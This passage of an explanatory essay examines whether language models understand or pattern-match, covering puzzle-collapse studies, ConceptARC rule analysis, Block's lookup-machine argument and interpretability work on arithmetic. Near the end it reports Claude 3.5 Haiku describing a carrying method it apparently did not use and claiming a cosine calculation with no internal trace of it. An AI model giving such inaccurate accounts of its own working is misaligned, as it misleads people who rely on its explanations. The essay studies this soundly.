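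In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They pointed out that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of words, and its accuracy still collapsed.

Even a small, constant error rate produces a steep fall in success on the Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. A sudden collapse may therefore not be evidence of pattern matching. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) interpret it that way in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, because they expect genuine reasoning to get worse gradually as puzzles grow. The table shows the chance of finishing without a mistake.

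| Disks | Moves | If each move is 99% reliable | If each move is 99.9% reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

A careful person who got 99% of moves right would start failing Tower of Hanoi puzzles at about the same size as the models did. But a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which suggests it got about 99.9% of moves right. At that rate, it should have solved most eight-disk puzzles. It mostly failed them, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzles grew. Someone who had mastered the method would probably slow down or lose their place in a longer puzzle, but would have no reason to make more mistakes in the first 40 moves.

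Other researchers removed the disputed features. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found that no answers were cut off in its Tower of Hanoi tests, so the length limit wasn't the main cause of failure there.

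By contrast, when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini on only solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, including the 11-move puzzle that earlier models had failed. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty.

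Later models still fail when puzzles get hard enough. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle, and accuracy often fell by more than 50% beyond some level of difficulty. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives results for GPT-5 on five examples of each puzzle at each of four levels:

| Puzzle | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
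| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tents | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Keen | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Galaxies | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Solo | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

On the hard Galaxies puzzles, GPT-5 wrote only about a quarter as much as on the easy ones, much like the models in 2025. The Solo results are the most useful for separating competence from performance. GPT-5 solved none of the easy puzzles but nearly all of the harder ones, so it can't have lacked the ability. It also wrote less on the easy puzzles than on the trivial ones, so it may have misread the task or stopped too soon. Someone who tested only the easy level would have concluded that GPT-5 couldn't do Solo at all.

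None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. They also compared models with each other, not with people, so we don't know how many people could write out 255 correct moves without a board in front of them.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also give the right answer for a reason that won't carry over to other cases. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) checked for this by asking models for both the answer and the rule they had found. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 fairly simple ARC-style puzzles, each built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different".

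The models received each grid as a table of numbers that coded each colour as a number. In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to take the second smallest of the numbers that appear least often. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. Beger and colleagues sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

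OpenAI's o3 got 75.6% of the grids right when it could use Python, slightly more than the 73% people scored in an earlier study. But about 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure was also about 27%, and Claude's about 19%.

The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues couldn't classify the rules for another 19% or so of people's right answers, where the rules were unclear or missing. If all of those answers relied on unintended rules, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures instead of numbers, so they couldn't have used a rule about the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use similar shortcuts if they saw the numbers, but nobody has tested this. Their main point still holds, because other researchers had treated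 high scores on the number version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

When the models saw pictures instead, the error went the other way, and their scores understated how often they had found the intended rule. o3 got only 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The gap arose because the models often struggled just to recognise the size of a grid.

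The stated rules are not a direct record of how the models reached their answers. They matched the models' grids in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, but a model could still have produced the rule after the grid. Each model also tried 48 puzzles three times, and its three rules for a puzzle fell into the same category in only about 55% of cases.

An unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one, since it may fit every example. Testing it on more grids can show whether it keeps working. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate model they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen had fully grasped 63.5% of the rules and none of the others, it would have solved all ten grids on 63.5% of the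 puzzles. If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have done so on about 1%. The models seem to have found a reliable rule for some puzzles, but for many others they seem to have either found an unreliable rule or applied a rule unreliably.

### What a fair comparison with people needs

For a fair comparison, people and models need the same instructions and the same chance to practise. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received training and feedback, while the models were given no examples. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting.

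People and models also need to be given the same versions of the questions, in a form that makes similar demands on both. With the shuffled alphabet, people can keep looking back at the new letter order. In ConceptARC, people saw colours, while models received numbers. Giving both groups both formats would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the format. Both groups also need the original and altered versions of other questions, such as word problems with and without an irrelevant fact.

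A fair comparison between a person and a machine may require different test conditions for each. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, point out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without getting tired. A person who works through hundreds of puzzles may start making mistakes from fatigue. Splitting the questions among different people, in short sessions, would avoid this. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes Mitchell's suggestion that researchers borrow methods from the study of babies and animals, where psychologists also can't assume that the subject approaches a task as an adult would.

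A fair comparison has to count human mistakes too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that critics examine a machine's score closely but rarely look as hard at how researchers chose and scored the human equivalent. Critics may then compare the machine with an idealised person who never makes mistakes. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that if we excuse people's mistakes as performance errors, we may have to excuse some of the models' mistakes too.

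An average human score also doesn't show what kinds of mistakes people make. Ying and colleagues distinguish human-level systems, which are as accurate as people, from human-like ones, which also make similar mistakes and are unsure about the same questions. Online workers and the models of 2019 both made mistakes on HANS, but only the models' mistakes followed the word-overlap shortcut. For the Tower of Hanoi, it would be useful to have people write out the moves for five to eight disks, with the same example the models were given and no board, and record where each person first goes wrong. If people also made their first mistake earlier in the larger puzzles, the models' early mistakes would no longer be good evidence that the models hadn't grasped the method.

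## Whether any test of answers can reveal how they were produced

Comparing a machine's mistakes with people's can rule out some explanations of how it works, but a machine that made no mistakes would leave nothing to compare. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that even a machine whose replies always made sense might have no intelligence.

### Block's lookup machine

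Block argued against a view associated with the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The view holds that being intelligent, in the sense of being able to think at all, means having the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types.

Block imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which at least one side always makes sense. The list would be enormous but finite, because people can type only so many letters in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. It could pass any one-hour test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence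 of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking in advance.

Block compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games look brilliant, but we can't judge his own ability from them. Block concluded that two systems could respond identically to every possible question while only one of them was intelligent, because their internal processing differed.

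A machine that looks up stored answers could pass a skill-stratified test more easily than it could hold a conversation. It needs only 2,000 entries to pass a fixed set of 2,000 labelled questions, however carefully the designers have varied the skills and formats. Drawing questions at random from a very large set, as Skill-Mix does, defeats a table that small but not Block's imaginary one, which covers everything. How relevant his machine is to real models therefore depends on how large its table would have to be.

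### A table for ten-digit sums

There are 10¹⁰ whole numbers with up to ten digits, so a table of every sum of two such numbers needs 10²⁰ entries. At five bytes an answer, the table would be about 30 billion times the size of a model with eight billion parameters stored at two bytes each. The training data couldn't supply the entries either. If each of the 50 billion sentences in RedPajama, the public collection used in the Skill-Mix estimate, contained a different sum from the table, they would cover one entry in two billion.

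A fairly short test can therefore rule out pure lookup. If a model gets 100 random ten-digit sums right, we can be about 95% confident that it would get at least 97% of all such sums right, and no existing model could store that many answers.

But other methods need far fewer resources. For example, a model could split the numbers into blocks of digits, look up the sum of each pair of blocks, and carry a 1 to the next block when necessary.

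| Digits added at once | Entries needed | Lookups for each sum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 200 | 10 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 billion | 2 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1 |

The first row shows the method children learn at school, which needs an entry for each of the 100 pairs of digits, with and without a carry. Even this method relies on looking up stored sums, so the difference between remembering sums and calculating them is partly one of degree.

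Other shortcuts give the right answer almost every time. Suppose a model decides whether to carry into a column by checking only the three columns to its right. It will go wrong when each of the three adds up to 9 and a carry comes in from further right, which happens in about three random ten-digit sums in a thousand. A test of 100 random sums would miss this flaw about 73% of the time. A single question could expose it, but the tester has to think of the shortcut first to choose that question. For example, the model would answer 4,444,444,445 + 5,555,555,555 with 9,999,990,000 instead of 10,000,000,000.

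The argument from size also fails for small numbers. There are only a million sums of two numbers below 1,000, and a model with billions of parameters could plausibly store them all. So correct answers to sums like those in most school problems can't rule out a lookup table.

### Whether the right abilities are enough

Block considered the objection that his machine is impossible. He estimated that an hour's conversation might have 100 sentences, each chosen from 10¹⁵ meaningful ones, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence. His argument gives us no reason to suspect that any real model is a giant table.

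Some philosophers would keep the definition. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved like a speaker of a language in every essential way, we would have as much right to say it knows the language as we would with a person, however different its mechanism. By the same reasoning, understanding addition would just be the ability to add, explain, check and apply sums in the right circumstances.

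Block agreed with part of this. He thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films were intelligent just because their minds worked differently. He insisted only that some mechanisms, such as his machine's giant table, are too simple to count as intelligent. A defender of Dummett's view could still accept that the table understands. The disagreement then rests on intuitions about a machine nobody could build, and those intuitions may not be reliable.

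As a compromise, Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence be defined as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that avoids a combinatorial explosion. This definition works well for addition, where each extra digit makes the full table 100 times larger but the school method still needs only 200 entries. Block replied that accepting the definition would mean conceding his main point, because it sets a condition on the internal process. He also doubted that people would meet the condition, since human thinking may only postpone the explosion long enough to be useful.

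Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, can accept Block's verdict on the table more easily, because they can say the table lacks the network of interacting states that makes up a mind. Block doubted functionalism too. He imagined a robot that works out your replies by consulting a description of your psychology, and thought it might simulate your thoughts without having any. He admitted that this part of his case was incomplete.

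He also admitted that he couldn't say much about the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, except that it might involve general principles of learning and problem solving. His argument therefore shows that a pure table isn't enough for intelligence, but not how to classify anything between a table and a general method.

### Narrow rules in Llama and two paths in Claude

Real models seem to fall in that gap. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four models, mainly Llama3-8B, do arithmetic. It used problems with numbers up to about 1,000, each of which Llama3-8B reads as a single unit instead of separate digits.

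Researchers gave the model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of one part of the model with that part's activity on another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much this changed the probability of the right answer. They traced the final stage of the calculation to about 200 neurons, which are units whose activity is a single number, in each of the later layers. These neurons made up 1.5% of each layer's neurons and accounted for most of the model's performance.

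Many of these neurons responded to a narrow pattern. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of answers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even or when the result had a particular remainder. No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. For example, 158 is the only number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8 and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Each neuron adds a little support to many possible answers, and the model gives the answer with the most support.

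Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern. This is weak evidence, because they compared each neuron with many candidate patterns and required only a 60% overlap. Their next experiment is more convincing. When they disabled the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

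The account explains mistakes less well. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, although their neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Nikankin and colleagues also point out that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. If the estimate were 92 and the last digit 5, the nearest match would be 95, the correct sum. This method always works if the estimate is off by less than 5. It would be much harder to use for ten-digit numbers, because the estimate would have to be within 5 of a sum in the billions.

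When someone asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but had to develop its own way of doing them. Asking a model to explain its working therefore doesn't reliably reveal its method. Explanations can be accurate, though. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal signs that the model had worked out the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model claimed to have calculated it, but Anthropic found no sign of the calculation. The model may still have done it, because Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

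### Formats, months and carries

Work from 2026 suggests that these mechanisms are more general than "a bag of heuristics" implies, but it leaves much unexplained.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as stories. The format greatly affected accuracy. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in stories. The researchers found a core set of neurons that the model used for all three formats, though we might have guessed from the scores alone that it had a separate habit for each. Disabling those neurons badly damaged the model's arithmetic, while disabling the same number of random ones had little effect.

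They then took problems that the model had solved when written as code or as a story but failed when written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80–85% of the multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the successful and failed attempts used the same mechanism, but its activity differed. The evidence for shared neurons is strong, but the corrections are harder to interpret. Some of the copied activity came from layers where the answer can already be read, so the researchers may partly have been copying the answer.

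In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B also uses its addition mechanism for questions about the calendar and the clock. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the month question into an unrelated addition, the model tended to answer 14. It sometimes answered 114, perhaps because months never require a hundreds digit and the copied activity didn't specify one.

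Researchers traced a model's addition to 28 neurons in one layer, which fall into groups that track the sum in repeating cycles of different lengths. A cycle of 2 shows whether the sum is odd or even, and a cycle of 10 gives its last digit. This is more orderly than a loose collection of narrow rules, though it may not be the whole mechanism. The researchers had to make the altered signals ten times as strong as the natural ones to change the model's answers by altering the cycles.

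Their experiment also separates the ability to add from the ability to convert a sum to a month, which a test of answers would not distinguish. The model often got months wrong when the answer ran past December. When it did, copying its internal activity into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63% of the time. This means the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum to a month.

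We know much less about longer numbers, which require carrying. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied sums of two, four and six digits in Olmo-3-7B. A simple classifier could identify the carries from the model's internal activity. But when Dalton altered that activity to switch a carry on or off, the answer rarely changed as it should have. The better of two main methods gave the predicted answer for 8 of 64 pairs of problems in the fully trained model, and the other never did.

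The model may not use the carry information that the classifier found, or Dalton may have altered the wrong part of it. Dalton doesn't claim to know which, but points out that earlier studies also hadn't found a mechanism that changes a digit and correctly updates the carry. So the known addition mechanisms may be incomplete. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that models represent a carry as a continuous quantity and round it, with some noise, to get a digit. If so, attempts to switch the carry cleanly between 0 and 1 could fail even if the model uses it.

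Small models trained only on arithmetic give clearer results. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) worked out the algorithm used by a model trained on five-digit addition. The researchers then copied that model into a larger one and trained the larger one mostly on subtraction. It reused the addition circuits for both operations. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found an explicit representation of carries in a small multiplication model. The paper argues that this doesn't contradict the evidence of heuristics in large models, because those models' training data never forced them to learn a systematic carry. That seems plausible, and if it's right, the heuristics in Llama don't show a limit on what such networks can learn.

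Models can also write out their steps, which puts part of the calculation into readable text. Dalton had three versions of Olmo, from successive stages of training, finish sums using each other's written reasoning. All three were most accurate with the final version's reasoning. Blocking the final version's access to passages about carries also changed its later predictions more than blocking random passages did. The written steps therefore contributed to the answers, though they need not describe everything the model does internally.

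All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones may add differently.

### What the word "understanding" requires

The Llama mechanism is pattern matching in the ordinary sense, because its neurons respond to patterns in the numbers. It also has some of what we would expect from abstraction, because it gives right answers to new combinations of numbers, in several formats and even for months. It is more useful to ask how far the mechanism extends, and the answer may differ for three-digit sums, ten-digit sums and dates, so asking whether it is pattern matching or abstraction seems too coarse.

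Two researchers could agree on what every neuron in a language model does and still disagree about whether to say the model understands, because they have different views of what understanding requires.

John Pavlus's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes a similar disagreement about reasoning as far from settled. Pavlus contrasts the collapse of reasoning models in *The Illusion of Thinking* with the gold medals such models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He defines reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through steps that logically follow from each other. As with the Unique Games proof, correct written steps don't show how a model found them.

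In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) finds similar divisions over the Turing Test. Some people think language models have passed it and so show signs of intelligence, some think they have passed but aren't intelligent, and others think they haven't passed. The first two groups disagree about what passing shows, so better scores alone won't resolve their dispute.

People who think the process matters have Block's philosophical argument, but they can also argue on practical grounds that knowing the process helps us predict how a model will answer questions nobody has asked. For example, if a model adds by estimating the size of the sum and working out its last digit, we should expect trouble with long numbers however well it does on short ones. But people who hold this view need to say which processes count as understanding. Requiring the method taught in school would be the chauvinism that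 Block rejected, and would also exclude people who add 59 by adding 60 and subtracting 1.

People who think reliable ability is enough for understanding don't value the mechanism in itself, so they don't have to rank mechanisms. They still have a reason to look inside the model, because no test can include every question the ability should cover. A model that checks only three columns for carries lacks the full ability to add, and examining its mechanism might reveal this when 100 random sums would not.

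A third option is to stop using the word "understanding" and report measurable properties instead. Alan Turing proposed something similar when he suggested asking whether machines could pass his test rather than whether they can think. A modern version would use several measurements, such as accuracy by number of digits, by format and by length of carry, and whether the model uses the same mechanism for different tasks. Melanie Mitchell argues in an interview with Quanta Magazine that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition, which she describes as a kind of "alien intelligence". Someone could agree with her that we need better measurements and still want to keep the word.

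The usual objection to replacing the word "understands" with a list of measurements is that the list doesn't show which ones matter. "Understands addition" is a useful summary for a pupil because the abilities it covers usually come together. Someone who can add 20 and 10 and knows the months can usually work out which month comes twenty months after October. Llama-3.1-8B can get the sum right internally and still name the wrong month, so a separate score for each step is more informative for its users than the word.
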